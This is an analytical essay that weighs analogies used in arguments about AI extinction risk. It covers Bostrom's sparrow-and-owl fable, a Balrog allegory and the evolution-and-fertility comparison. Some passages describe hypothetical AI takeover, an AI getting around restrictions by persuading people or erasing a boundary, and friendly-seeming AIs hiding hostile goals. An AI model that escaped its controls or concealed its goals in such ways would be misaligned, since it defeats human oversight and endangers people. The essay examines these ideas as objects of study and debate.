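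More than a year before the essay, Yudkowsky, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, had replied to demands of this kind with another parable. A spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme tells the public to ignore elaborate theories and look at the record, which is that every investor has received 144 percent of their money back after two years. In a Ponzi scheme, the payments to earlier investors come from later ones. If the scheme earns nothing and everyone cashes out after two years, each round must bring in 1.44 times as much as the round before:

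money needed after n rounds = money in the first round × 1.44ⁿ

The scheme's record stays perfect until the new money runs out, but the scheme needs about 38 times the original sum after twenty years and about 1,470 times after forty.

This is a good counterexample to the idea that a record always beats a theory. But the theory that somebody is running a Ponzi scheme passes Barnett and colleagues' test, because it implies that an auditor who opened the books today would find no profits. The parable justifies trusting a theory with checkable consequences of that kind, so Yudkowsky and Soares need an equivalent of the audit for it to support their argument.

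Defenders also reply that an ending can be easier to predict than the steps before it. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute may decay at any moment, but the chance that it will last an hour is 1/2⁶⁰, less than one in a billion billion. But physicists learned the half-life by observing other atoms, and it also implies that half of a large sample will decay within one minute. A theory precise enough to make the ending nearly certain can usually be used to predict something about the earlier steps too.

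### "But AI is different"

Critics who cite reassuring precedents often hear that AI is too different for those precedents to apply. *But AI is Different* (AgentMa, 2026) claims that this premise supports most arguments for AI catastrophe. Its pseudonymous writer gives three examples of a precedent and the reply to it. People have controlled coerced populations for millennia, but a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any slave. Humans and chimpanzees don't single-mindedly maximize anything, but a sufficiently intelligent AI would find ways to do so. A shortage of computing power keeps current AI systems from runaway self-improvement, but a smarter system would get around it.

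AgentMa objects that this kind of answer can defeat any precedent. Nobody has specified the future system, so a writer can always claim it differs in whatever way the argument requires. No observation can then change anyone's mind, and AgentMa thinks this is why well-informed people with the same facts estimate the risk at anywhere from 1 to 50 percent.

Some of the three answers are worse than others, though. Slaveholders kept control because they were better armed and organized than the people they enslaved, and they lost it where this advantage failed, as in Haiti in the 1790s. An AI more capable than its controllers would therefore differ in a feature the precedent depends on, and it is fair to say so. The answer about maximizing is much weaker because it does not identify what stops humans and chimpanzees from maximizing, so we cannot use it to tell whether an AI would lack that restraint.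 The third example concerns facts that change quickly. AI now does part of the work of AI research, so the precedent is less reassuring than it was, but people can study whether computing power limits the process without assuming anything about what a superintelligence could get around.

Even a good reason for rejecting a precedent may prove less than it seems to. *AI is not normal technology* criticizes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for concluding that AI is a normal technology because its effects arrive gradually. It argues that a change can be slow and still be unlike any earlier one. This is correct and removes one reason to be calm, but we would need a separate argument about what AI will do to expect catastrophe.

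AgentMa also argues that since historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, we should trust armchair predictions about an unprecedented technology even less. Luci, a self-described AI agent that admitted having a stake in the question, replied in a comment on *But AI is Different* that this counts equally against confidence that AI resembles earlier cases. If neither kind of confidence is justified, we are left very uncertain, and great uncertainty about a possible disaster is a standard reason for caution. Another commenter, Vivek S, thought history a good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy but a poor one to whether it will take over all mental work, because electricity and television had no comparable way of doing that. Both replies seem right, but neither supports the very high probabilities that AgentMa was criticizing.

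### Whether each side applies its standards evenly

In the discussion of his 2024 post, Barnett said that readers on LessWrong object much more when he compares AI to domesticated animals than when he compares it to aliens, although nobody has ever met an alien. He admitted that he was relying on his own unreliable memory. One reader defended the difference, arguing that people take "alien" mainly to mean that they don't know what to expect, whereas a familiar comparison can make them overconfident. Barnett answered that the word makes him think of Hollywood invaders bent on extermination. The same reader suggested a simpler explanation, that people everywhere put more effort into criticizing bad arguments when they also reject the conclusion. Barnett's impression is only anecdotal so far, but someone could test it by counting objections to matched pairs of analogies.

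People who worry about AI do sometimes reject alarming comparisons, as Manheim does in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*. But one of the differences he stresses is that disease control has mandatory reporting and established laboratory standards, while the response to AI lags behind the risk. On this point he objects that the comparison is too reassuring, so the paper is a weak example of someone criticizing an argument for being too pessimistic.

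Consistency is a more serious problem for anyone who uses evolution as evidence. If a superintelligence would be so unlike everything before it that we can learn nothing from dogs, slaves and earlier technologies, then we can learn nothing from apes either. If Yudkowsky and Soares say only that AI is different, they rule out their own best comparison along with everyone else's. They can avoid this by explaining which features each comparison depends on, as they tried to do when they argued that human kindness came from circumstances AI does not share.

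The critics are no more consistent, since Barnett and colleagues object to arguing by allegory but rely on several comparisons themselves. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, which shows that there is a wide range of power between helplessness and omnipotence. The analogy is fair, although it cannot show how long AI systems will stay within that range. They also argue that training does produce the values it aims at, because a person raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably come to condemn it too. One critic replied that societies have had much less success in teaching people to avoid extramarital sex. Like Cotra, who chose an example that came out badly, Barnett and colleagues chose one that fit their argument.

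Their most revealing comparison concerns a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker could be planning to poison everybody, but without specific evidence we rightly dismiss the idea, and they think we should likewise dismiss the idea that friendly AIs are hiding hostile goals. The reasoning behind this is easier to check when we write it as odds:

odds of hostility afterward = odds of hostility beforehand × (chance of friendly behavior if hostile ÷ chance of friendly behavior if not)

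A poisoner and a generous coworker would both hand round the cookies, so the fraction is close to 1 and the cookies are almost no evidence either way. We eat them because we know from long experience that coworkers hardly ever poison people. Yudkowsky and Soares also think the fraction is close to 1 for AI, since developers train chatbots to sound friendly whatever their goals may be. But nobody has comparable experience of AI systems powerful enough to gain from turning on us, and the two sides disagree about how likely such systems are to be hostile in the first place. The cookie comparison is therefore reassuring only to someone who already believes that hostile AIs will be as rare as coworkers who poison people.

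## Can an invented story support a conclusion? The sparrows and the owl

People have at least met coworkers who bring cookies, but nobody has seen sparrows raise an owl. Bostrom made up the flock, its plan and Scronkfinkle's warning, and he could have given the story any ending he liked. Anyone who claims that parables can be evidence has to explain how one like this could be. If parables can't be evidence, the story is at best an illustration and at worst a distraction from the real arguments.

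Yudkowsky has written many stories about AI, but in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) he objected to reasoning from such stories. He complained that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, the first thing he heard about was the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. A novelist picks events because they make a good story, so they are not a sample of what tends to happen. Even Cotra's chimpanzee is better evidence than fiction because it is a real animal, however selectively she chose it.

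Stories can contain true facts, though. Readers argued about this after Yudkowsky published another dialogue featuring the alien Klurl. One accused him of using fictional evidence, and another replied that Klurl's examples were real. Both had a point, because a true example is as good evidence inside a story as outside it, but an author who knows how things turned out can make a character guess better than a real person would. So we need to separate what Bostrom invented in the sparrow story from what is true.

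### What the danger rests on

Suppose the story's conclusion is that the owl would destroy the flock. Hesse's table then looks like this:

| | Sparrows and owl (source) | People and advanced AI (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | the flock wants a helper stronger than any sparrow | developers want AI more capable than any person |
| | it expects help with nests, the old, the young and the cat | they expect help with work, science and care |
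| | it puts off taming until it has an egg | they build stronger AI before anyone can control it reliably |
| Negative analogy | an owl hatches with an owl's instincts | people build and train AI |
| Neutral analogy | owls eat small birds | disputed: would AI have any reason to harm people? |
| Inferred similarity | the grown owl kills the flock | advanced AI may kill people |

The entries for the sparrows under "positive analogy" all come from Bostrom's text, but readers have to supply the fact that owls eat small birds.

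Without that fact, nothing in the left-hand column leads to a massacre. Pastus says a crow chick or a baby weasel might also do, and readers still expect disaster, because crows raid nests and weasels kill small birds. If he had suggested a gosling, the flock would have had the same hopes and still not known how to train a much stronger helper, but readers would expect some trampled nests at worst.

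The story meets Bartha's first condition once readers supply the required connection, which is well established because it comes from zoology, not from Bostrom's imagination. But that connection depends on features that AI doesn't share. Owls are carnivores that inherit the instinct to hunt, and sparrows are a suitable size for prey. AI systems don't eat and have no ancestors that hunted. These differences are critical, so the argument fails Bartha's second condition.

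A defender can describe the owl more generally, as a powerful creature that wants something it can get by harming the flock. AI could have a counterpart to that, but we can't find out whether it does by thinking about owls, and a different animal makes the opposite answer feel just as natural. In an article for the Acton Institute, the pastor Trevor Sutton compares the sparrows with the rabbits in Richard Adams's novel *Watership Down*, who feed an injured seagull named Kehaar. He then searches for other warrens for them. Patheos' *A Parable for Artificial Intelligence* discusses Sutton's article and ends by asking whether AI is an owl or a seagull. That is the right question, but neither story helps to answer it. Kehaar helps the rabbits because Adams wrote him that way, and some large gulls swallow young rabbits in real life.

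### A counterpart to the owl's appetite

According to *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), the science writer Michael Shermer thinks most prophecies of AI doom fail at this point. He objects that they rest on a false analogy between human and computer nature, because people have emotions and computers do not. The survey replies that nobody has shown that AI will lack emotions, and that the danger would remain if it did. A machine might harm us in pursuit of its goal, and whether we call it aggressive is only a matter of definition. This is a good answer to Shermer, but it replaces the owl's hunger with a claim about goals, which needs its own argument.

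Bostrom makes his argument about machines in the rest of his book. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique, breaks it into separate propositions. A system that is intelligent enough compared with its rivals gains a "decisive strategic advantage," a technological lead large enough to dominate the world. Systems with very different final goals will also pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as making themselves more intelligent, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. The threat comes from a rapid rise in ability combined with goals that nobody can predict. The critique objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a measurable way. Serious or not, that flaw is in the argument about machines, so changing the animals in the fable would not affect it.

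Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, set out a related argument in four steps, without taking a position on whether it succeeds:

1. Any goal we specify for an AI will be imperfect, because ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are very hard to define exactly.
2. Unless something constrains it, an AI with a flawed goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
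3. Taken to the extreme, this disruption kills us, because we need those surroundings to live. The AI may also have a reason to remove us before we object.
4. Restrictions won't hold a sufficiently powerful AI, because the world offers too many ways around them.

They illustrate the first two steps with an AI that is supposed to maximize the number of smiling humans. It discovers that microscopic pictures of smiling humans satisfy its instructions even better, and takes the earth apart to make more of them. They illustrate the last step with a robot whose makers draw a chalk circle around it and order it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to carry out its plans, build a helper out of its own parts, or rub out the chalk.

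If this argument is sound, it fills the gap in the table. Its conclusion covers only an AI that pursues its goal with unlimited power, and Kovarik and colleagues leave open whether anyone could build one. The first step is also easier to accept than to use, because a goal can be imperfect without being deadly. The argument needs the imperfections to be of a kind that matters when a machine pushes them to the limit. The picture-making machine is also not much like an owl, since it never has enough pictures and an owl stops hunting when it has eaten enough.

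### Taming before the egg

Scronkfinkle's advice to work on taming first is easier to defend than his prediction. Pastus put taming off because it sounded so difficult. That is a bad reason whether or not owls eat sparrows, because a job that takes longer has to start earlier to meet a deadline.

A little algebra makes the advice precise. Suppose that the flock needs F days to find an egg, and that the owl then takes G days to become too strong to control. Learning to tame an owl takes T days of work with an owl at hand. If the sparrows follow Pastus and begin only when they have the egg, they will be ready in time if

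T ≤ G

If a few of them begin at once, they gain the days of the search. But they have no owl to practice on, so they work at only a fraction r of the normal speed until the egg arrives. They will be ready in time if

T ≤ rF + G

Let T be 100 days, G 60 and F 50. Pastus's plan is 40 days too slow. Starting at once succeeds if r is 0.9, because the sparrows do 105 days' worth of work before the owl is grown. If r is 0.5, they do only 85, and the flock must delay the search by 30 days to make up the difference. If r is zero, neither an early start nor a delay helps, and the flock must choose between learning on a live owl and doing without one.

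The fable contains two proposals that are easy to confuse. Scronkfinkle asks the whole flock to wait, while the sparrows who stay behind only start early on learning to tame an owl. Someone could agree that research on controlling AI should have begun long ago and still see no reason to delay building AI.

Both proposals assume that a grown owl might be dangerous, that at some point it can no longer be tamed, and that early work achieves something. Even a modest chance of losing the whole flock would be reason enough for a few sparrows to start work. When Bostrom's book came out in 2014, "no owl to practice on" fairly described the researchers' position. Today they can experiment on capable AI systems, and stronger ones keep arriving. This makes Pastus look less foolish, provided that what people learn from owlets is still true of adult owls.

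Douthat observes that people seldom restrain a technology before they have seen the harm. Governments signed the nuclear test ban treaties after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he finds it hard to imagine anyone in 1993 agreeing to regulate TikTok. This is a reason to expect the flock to ignore Scronkfinkle, but it doesn't make Scronkfinkle's advice any worse.

### Who supplies the moral

In *Models: Parables v Fables*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2010) uses "parable" and "fable" more narrowly than most people do. For her, a fable states its moral, while a parable leaves readers to work it out from other things they know. Her subject is scientific models of unreal situations, such as a ball rolling down a plane without friction, or an economy of workers who care only about leisure and income. She asks how people can learn about real balls and workers from these models.

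Her example of a fable comes from the eighteenth-century critic Gotthold Lessing. A marten eats a grouse, a fox kills the marten and a wolf kills the fox. The moral is that the weaker are always prey to the stronger. Lessing insisted that the fox is strong and doesn't merely resemble the strong. The moral describes the same events in more abstract words, which can also fit a worker with no union, no savings and no skills that employers want. For the worker, being prey means working long hours for low pay rather than being eaten.

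Physicists do something similar. If we watch a body moving on a flat surface with no forces acting on it, we might conclude that such bodies travel in straight lines. This is false on a sphere, where they follow great circles, but "such bodies take the shortest path" is true on both surfaces. Cartwright borrows from the philosopher Menno Rol the idea that climbing a ladder of abstraction can take us from a falsehood to a truth.

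She first compared models to fables, but later thought the comparison too optimistic because models rarely come with instructions on which ladder to climb, or how far. In this they resemble the biblical parable of the laborers in the vineyard. A landowner hires some men at dawn for a penny, hires others as late as the eleventh hour, and pays them all the same. Cartwright had always taken the story to mean that God accepts people who repent late. A lawyer friend of hers took it to mean that you get what you contract for and shouldn't complain if others get more. He applied it to a dispute at the insurance market Lloyd's of London, where investors who had sued over their losses didn't want to share a settlement with those who hadn't. We have to look beyond the story to choose between these readings.

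Bostrom called his story a fable, but by Cartwright's definition it is a parable. In Sutton's ending, the owl eats no sparrows but learns to build nests and gather food, and the sparrows gradually forget how to do these things themselves. The flock suffers because the owl is tame and helpful, so Scronkfinkle's research would not have saved the sparrows. This ending fits Bostrom's text as well as a massacre does.

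Even readers who agree that the story is about control have to decide how general to make its lesson. "Don't raise an owl before you can tame one" is too specific to help with AI. "Don't start anything dangerous until you know how to control it" would apply, but it is false as a general rule, because people learned to tame horses by handling horses. Generalizing a true lesson can therefore make it false. An intermediate version is that we shouldn't create something that could overpower all of us until we know how to control it. This is more convincing because the loss would be irreversible and nobody could learn from the mistake afterward, but readers have to supply that reason themselves because it isn't in the story.

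### Cases that economists make up

Economists often reason from invented worlds, and in *Economic Models as Analogies*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2013) try to explain why this is sensible. They agree that the models' assumptions are false, but they see many models as "theoretical cases," which are like observations except that the economist derives them by logic. Readers then judge how similar a real problem is to the case, as they would with an actual event.

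One of their examples is George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. A simple version runs as follows. Each seller knows how good his car is, and buyers can't tell. The cars are worth anything from nothing to $10,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth half as much again to a buyer. At any price p up to $10,000, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average car on sale is worth p/2 to its owner. To a buyer it is worth

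1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

which is less than the price. A higher price attracts no more cars and is an even worse deal. So nobody buys, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Akerlof invented his market just as Bostrom invented his sparrows, but Akerlof's result follows from his assumptions, and anyone can check that it does. The sparrows could count as a theoretical case if their fate followed from the set-up in the same way. We could add the assumptions that owls eat any sparrow they catch, that a grown owl can catch them all, and that upbringing makes no difference. The flock would then die, but that conclusion would only restate the assumptions, and a reader who wanted to apply the case to AI would have to ask whether AI resembles the owl in exactly those respects. The algebra about deadlines is a better candidate because, though very simple, it has a result that Pastus,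 at least, had missed.

Gilboa and colleagues go too far when they give theoretical cases the same standing as experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In theory, players who care only about money will make and accept tiny offers, but in experiments people behave differently. Gilboa and colleagues would keep both cases and ask which one a new situation resembles more. That is reasonable, but if the new situation involves people, the experiment has an advantage because it also involved people. They concede a related difference in a footnote: going over the same theoretical case again doesn't add to our belief in its prediction. So rereading the sparrow story gives a reader no new evidence.

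They are more convincing about why a case should be simple. In Michael Spence's model of education, able workers go to college partly to prove their ability to employers. A student who has learned this model can work out why a lawyer new in town might sign a five-year lease when a six-month one costs the same per month, or why a peacock grows such a heavy tail. If the model also included scholarships and people who go to college because they are bored, the student might never see what these cases have in common.

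Too much information can hide an important pattern. Before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal launch, NASA's officials had data showing that the rubber seals became less elastic in the cold. Catherine Elgin (2010) recounts in *Telling Instances* that they didn't see the pattern because so much other information surrounded it. She argues that a representation has to make a resemblance obvious as well as contain it. This is also the best argument for the sparrow story, because Pastus's mistake about deadlines is hard to miss when the characters are birds.

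### What the story can't leave out

A simple story still has to keep whatever the argument depends on. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary dispute about a rocket. Alice has pointed her rocket straight at the moon and is sure it will land there. Bob replies that the moon will have moved before it arrives. To judge his argument, they need a model in which the moon moves and the rocket takes time to get there, but they don't need an accurate theory of space flight. A model that includes both features but leaves out the moon's width looks better than one with a stationary moon, but it is still no use.

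Real figures show why the width matters. The moon travels at about 1 kilometer per second and has a radius of about 1,740 kilometers. If we ignore gravity, a rocket aimed at its center will hit it only if

flight time × 1 km per second < 1,740 km

which gives Alice about 29 minutes. A three-day flight would miss by well over 200,000 kilometers.

Kovarik and colleagues then list what a model needs to test their four-step argument about AI. It can't reduce human concerns to simple labels, so a model in which the AI chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" is uninformative. The AI must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything. The model must also include an outcome that represents human extinction and at least one way around the restrictions. Finally, the modeler must have tried to represent the real thing with some accuracy. Chess, for example, is a poor model for studying medieval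 war, though it is a fine one for studying chess itself.

The sparrow story fails most of these conditions. It does include a possible extinction, since the flock could die out. But nobody gives the owl a goal that might be slightly wrong, and the owl has no use for the trees except to sit in them. The story comes very close to having only two possible outcomes, in which the owl either helps the flock or eats it. It therefore can't test the argument we would need to apply Scronkfinkle's prediction to AI.

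His advice needs much less. To model it, a story needs only a search, a period of growth, a difficult skill to learn and some obstacle to learning it early, and Bostrom included all four. The fable is therefore a reasonable sketch of the timing problem, but it contains no numbers, so anyone applying it to AI has to find them elsewhere.

Kovarik and colleagues fear that a model meeting all their conditions might be too complicated for anyone to analyze, and that experiments might require building the dangerous systems themselves. In that case, present scientific methods could fail to detect the risk of extinction, if the risk is real. A simpler model would still be no more informative.

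### The dwarves and the Balrog

An allegory posted on a forum about AI risk led to an argument about how much a story's ending matters. It borrows from J. R. R. Tolkien's novels, in which dwarves mining a precious metal called mithril dig too deep and wake a demon, the Balrog. In the allegory, Thorin offers Bifur a job as a mithril miner. Bifur refuses because he thinks the mining will wake the Balrog and destroy Middle-earth. Thorin answers that other dwarves will keep digging whatever Bifur does. He adds that each miner contributes almost nothing to the danger, that every city needs mithril for its defense, and that any king who banned mining would lose his subjects to one who didn't.

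One reader remarked sarcastically that an allegory set up to force a conclusion must prove it. Others disputed the ending, since in Tolkien's version the Balrog kills only the local dwarves and a wizard eventually deals with it. One person replied that deeper Balrogs are stronger, and another that an all-seeing Eye destroys any Balrog that threatens the whole world. When a reader complained that the story was becoming less useful for thinking about AI, another asked whether that was because it hadn't gone the way he liked. The second reader argued that an allegory depends on the accuracy of its set-up and rules, not on its outcome.

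That principle is correct, and it led them to a better question, which is whether government security services could stop an AI that became powerful very quickly. The Eye matters only if something in the real world corresponds to it, and the reader who defended it had those services in mind. The other reader doubted that they could stop such an AI. People can investigate this without settling what happens in Middle-earth.

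The part of the set-up about incentives can be checked in the same way. Another reader pointed out that nobody knows where the Balrog is, so each miner's digging is like a roll of the dice. If each of n miners independently has a chance p of waking it, then

chance that somebody wakes it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 10,000 miners and a chance of 1 in 10,000 each, this comes to about 63 percent. Every miner can truthfully say that his own contribution is tiny, but if the Balrog would kill a million dwarves, the last miner to join adds about 37 deaths on average. The calculation doesn't refute Thorin's other excuse, that somebody else would take the job anyway. Whether that is true depends on how easily the company could replace Bifur.

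None of this depends on what a Balrog is, and one reader thought the story fitted fossil fuels and climate change better than AI. The story is a theoretical case about people who share a danger and each profit from making it worse. It assumes rather than shows that AI is such a danger. The writer, a teacher, admitted as much and said the allegory was meant to communicate a set of beliefs. By the same standard, Bostrom lost nothing by leaving the sparrows' story unfinished, because no ending would have added evidence.

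## Did evolution fail to get what it selected for?

Unlike the fables, the comparison with evolution has to fit the facts of biology. Bartha's first condition requires a clear connection in the source case. Here, the claimed connection is that selection for inclusive genetic fitness produced minds that don't pursue it. We can check both halves of this claim without mentioning AI. Some critics deny that natural selection ever selected for fitness, while others deny that humans have departed from it.

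### Whether fitness was a target

Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) that selection acts on particular traits and that fitness only measures how strongly it favors them. When factory smoke blackened English cities, birds found pale peppered moths more easily, so selection favored dark ones and they became common. When the air cleared, selection favored pale moths again, and they returned.

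Sotala also imagines a hobbyist who breeds moths to be pale. Suppose that color depends on a single gene with a pale version and a dark version. Of 100 moths, 36 have two pale copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies, which makes 120 pale copies and 80 dark ones. The hobbyist allows all 36 of the palest moths to breed, along with 36 of the mixed ones and 8 of the darkest. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the next generation receives

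pale copies = 36 × 100 + 36 × 50 = 5,400

dark copies = 36 × 50 + 8 × 100 = 2,600

Dividing by the starting numbers gives a fitness of 45 for the pale version and 32.5 for the dark one. The hobbyist wanted pale moths, not a fitness of 45, and the two figures measure how strongly the breeding favored the pale version.

People who study the subject take this position seriously. *Concepts of fitness and selection* compares four definitions of fitness and finds that under each of them fitness measures the intensity of selection, so biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* describes a similar division among philosophers, some of whom define natural selection by differences in fitness and others by the effects of a trait.

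If Sotala is right, we should ask whether people pursue the particular things selection favored, such as looking after their children, and they mostly do.

One reader accepted nearly all of Sotala's biology but still considered natural selection a reasonable comparison. The hobbyist's choice of color determines the fitness of pale moths, but in the wild a color spreads only if it helps moths survive and breed. The reader also mentioned AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against versions of itself. A tactic that wins early in training stops winning once the opponents learn to counter it. Sotala answered that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, whereas selection can reverse completely. For example, bacteria benefit from making a poison and its antidote until all their surviving rivals are immune, after which making the poison wastes energy. The reader replied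 that a winning position also looks different against different opponents.

The reader has the better argument here. Pale and dark coloring each helped moths leave more offspring when selection favored it, and we can use that shared effect to predict which color will spread next. Sotala is right that nothing in nature aims at fitness as an engineer aims at a result, but the argument from evolution requires only that traits spread because they raised fitness. He also accepts a modest version of the argument, in which our drives keep working as before even when they no longer have the same effect on fitness. He objects to the claim that people now do something completely unrelated to what selection favored.

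### Genes as molecules and as inherited traits

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people like having children and families but don't care about passing on DNA. In *A lot of people want kids*, a page of their book's online supplement, they imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different machinery, which prevents every illness and lengthens life without changing the person's personality. They expect that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it.

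*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), a blog post, objects that this relies on the wrong meaning of "gene." A molecular gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into a working molecule of RNA. A Mendelian gene is a unit of heredity, whatever it is made of. It is named after Gregor Mendel, who worked out rules of inheritance from pea plants without knowing about DNA.

The post argues that selection acts on units of heredity. If it favored sheer numbers of molecules, animals could do better by filling every cell with spare copies of their DNA, which would cost them very little. They don't do this, and human red blood cells even get rid of the copy they started with. Extra molecules make no difference unless they end up in new individuals who inherit the traits. (The post allows for borderline cases, such as viruses and pieces of DNA that copy themselves around the genome.)

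Yudkowsky and Soares concede that people may care about passing on some of their traits, but ask, "But genes, specifically?" The post's answer is that passing on traits is passing on genes. If so, a mother who hopes her daughter will inherit her ear for music already cares about something very close to what selection favored.

The imaginary treatment leaves out how the treated children would have children of their own. If the new machinery passed on the family's traits as DNA does, the parents would have changed only the material, but if the grandchildren's traits came from a catalog, they would have given up much more. The distinction between the two kinds of gene therefore weakens this thought experiment. It doesn't show that people are fitness maximizers, though, because wanting a few children who take after you is very different from wanting as many as possible.

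### Contraception and falling birth rates

People usually cite contraception as evidence that human behavior has departed from reproductive fitness. The world average has fallen from about five births per woman in 1950 to a little above two today, according to Geruso and Spears (2026) in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*. Two-thirds of people live in countries where the average is below two. Where lifetime births per woman have fallen to a low level, they have not recovered.

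The world as a whole may just have dropped below replacement, the rate that keeps a population stable in the long run. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports an estimate by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick of at most 2.19 births per woman in 2026, against a replacement rate of about 2.20. The United Nations figure is 2.23. The economists admit that the gap is within the margin of error, and they care more about the direction than the date. In 2025 the rate was 1.51 in Mexico, 1.35 in Iran and 0.87 in Thailand. Using the common benchmark of 2.1 for replacement, a country that stayed at Thailand's rate would have, without migration,

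size of each generation ÷ size of the one before = 0.87 / 2.1 ≈ 0.41

After three generations, it would be down to about 7 percent of its original size.

Sotala replies that people limited their families long before modern contraception. He quotes anthropological work on the Aché, foragers in Paraguay who killed about a fifth of their children, and on the Ayoreo of Bolivia, among whom researchers recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Foragers, who have to carry and feed their children for years, have smaller families than farmers, whose children can soon work. Sotala concludes that selection gave people several desires, including one for children, and a flexible way of weighing them, which still works as it always did. He adds that in one 2022 study only 22 percent of people neither had children nor wanted any.

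This corrects the simple story that people wanted only sex, and that condoms then broke the link between sex and babies. But infanticide among foragers may often have increased fitness. A mother who can carry only one child through the jungle may raise more children in the end by abandoning a newborn than by trying to keep both it and an older child. A couple with a spare bedroom and a full refrigerator doesn't face that tradeoff. The same way of weighing children against other things could therefore come close to maximizing surviving offspring in a forest and fall far short of it in a suburb, which is what the argument from evolution claims.

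The world average is still poor evidence of failure, because biologists usually measure fitness relative to the rest of the population. If everybody had half as many children, no version of a gene would become rarer relative to the others. Better evidence is that a person who could raise six children but chooses to have one will leave a smaller share of the next generation than they could have.

Even childlessness doesn't settle the matter. Rubin (2024), in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, discusses insect species in which some members never reproduce, which looks puzzling until we count the help they give to relatives. A childless aunt could also spread her genes by helping to raise her sister's children, but few childless people spend the time they save this way. Sperm banks provide clearer evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the banks pay donors, whereas men determined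 to spread their genes would pay the banks.

One reader in the debate about human success expected natural selection to correct the shortfall in births, as groups with few children gave way to groups with many, such as the Amish and people in much of Africa. This should happen eventually if people differ innately in how much they want children, but it may take a long time. The reader also expected less educated women to go on having more children. But in an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick report that the decline in fertility is mainly in poor and middle-income countries, and among women with less money and schooling.

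### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell reaches the opposite verdict in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). He measures success by the number of copies of human genes and gives a typical species of great ape a score of 1. On this scale humans score more than 10,000. The figure is about right, since there are over eight billion people and perhaps 250,000 wild chimpanzees:

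8,000,000,000 / 250,000 = 32,000

Cannell adds that if intelligence tended to stop species from reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of cities built by clever dinosaurs or elephants. The lack of ruins is weak evidence against that tendency, because no other species seems to have come near to building a city, which leaves humans as the only case.

A critic called TekhneMakre objected that natural selection doesn't favor large totals. It favors genes that become more common than their rivals, even if the whole species suffers. TekhneMakre's example was a gene that helps its carriers slightly but makes everybody less fertile as it spreads. To see how this could happen, let q be the share of a species that carries the gene, and suppose that each individual reproduces alone:

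offspring per non-carrier = 1.1 − 0.2q

offspring per carrier = 1.05 × (1.1 − 0.2q)

While the gene is rare, the species grows by about 10 percent per generation. Carriers always have 5 percent more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene's share rises from 1 percent to 99 percent in about 190 generations. By then the species is shrinking by about 5 percent per generation. Sotala takes a milder case from a textbook, in which some bushes evolve trunks and kill their neighbors by shading them. Once every plant is a tree, they produce less fruit than the bushes did, because they all use energy to grow trunks and still shade one another.

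Cannell replied that selection also works between groups and species, and that humans score well on any reasonable measure. TekhneMakre answered that selection within species accounts for nearly all of the design of human beings. TekhneMakre's view is more orthodox, but it doesn't show that humanity has failed. The shares of all the competing versions of a gene must add up to 1, so a relative measure can show how particular genes or people are doing, but not how a whole species is doing.

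Cannell and TekhneMakre continued their argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), much of which is about what people are trying to do. Cannell pointed out that in many species most individuals never reproduce, so individual failures prove nothing. TekhneMakre thought it mattered whether an individual would have reproduced more if it had tried, and said that many people obviously would have. Cannell gave examples of men who donate sperm for little or no money, or commit crimes to father more children. TekhneMakre accepted most of these examples but considered them very rare.

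They also disagreed about whether expectations for the future count as evidence. TekhneMakre hopes that people will eventually stop depending on DNA, and took such hopes as evidence that human goals differ from fitness. Cannell refused to count predictions, because someone arguing about whether AI will end in disaster can't assume that humanity is heading for one. TekhneMakre answered that people's present intentions are facts about the present. That is true, and it makes them good evidence about motives, but they are weaker evidence about how many descendants people will have.

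TekhneMakre eventually stopped saying that humans are misaligned with evolution, since evolution makes no plans and has no preferences about the distant future. The replacement term, "selection-misaligned," describes a mind that tries to achieve one thing although the process that produced it selected for another. This term better describes the connection that Bartha's condition requires, because it doesn't imply that evolution has a goal.

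### A broader measure

Katja Grace, in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), suggests that the spread of genes is too narrow a measure of humanity's evolutionary success. She starts from the familiar complaint that if people cared about spreading their genes, many families would have fifty children now that people are so rich. But she argues that natural selection, in its broadest sense, favors whatever tends to exist, including ideas, tools and the rocks at the bottoms of mountains. Humanity could destroy itself, but it also has a chance of spreading to other galaxies, so by this standard it may be doing extremely well.

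The writer Gwern replied that this was group selection under another name, and that selection can favor individuals who are driving their group to extinction. Another reader said that survival and expansion help with almost any goal, so it isn't surprising that people want them. An AI might want to survive for the same reason, but this wouldn't give it any reason to want what its makers want.

Existence is also a very easy test to pass. One reader noted that almost any process might count as a success, because everything ends in a cold, dead universe that will last an extremely long time.

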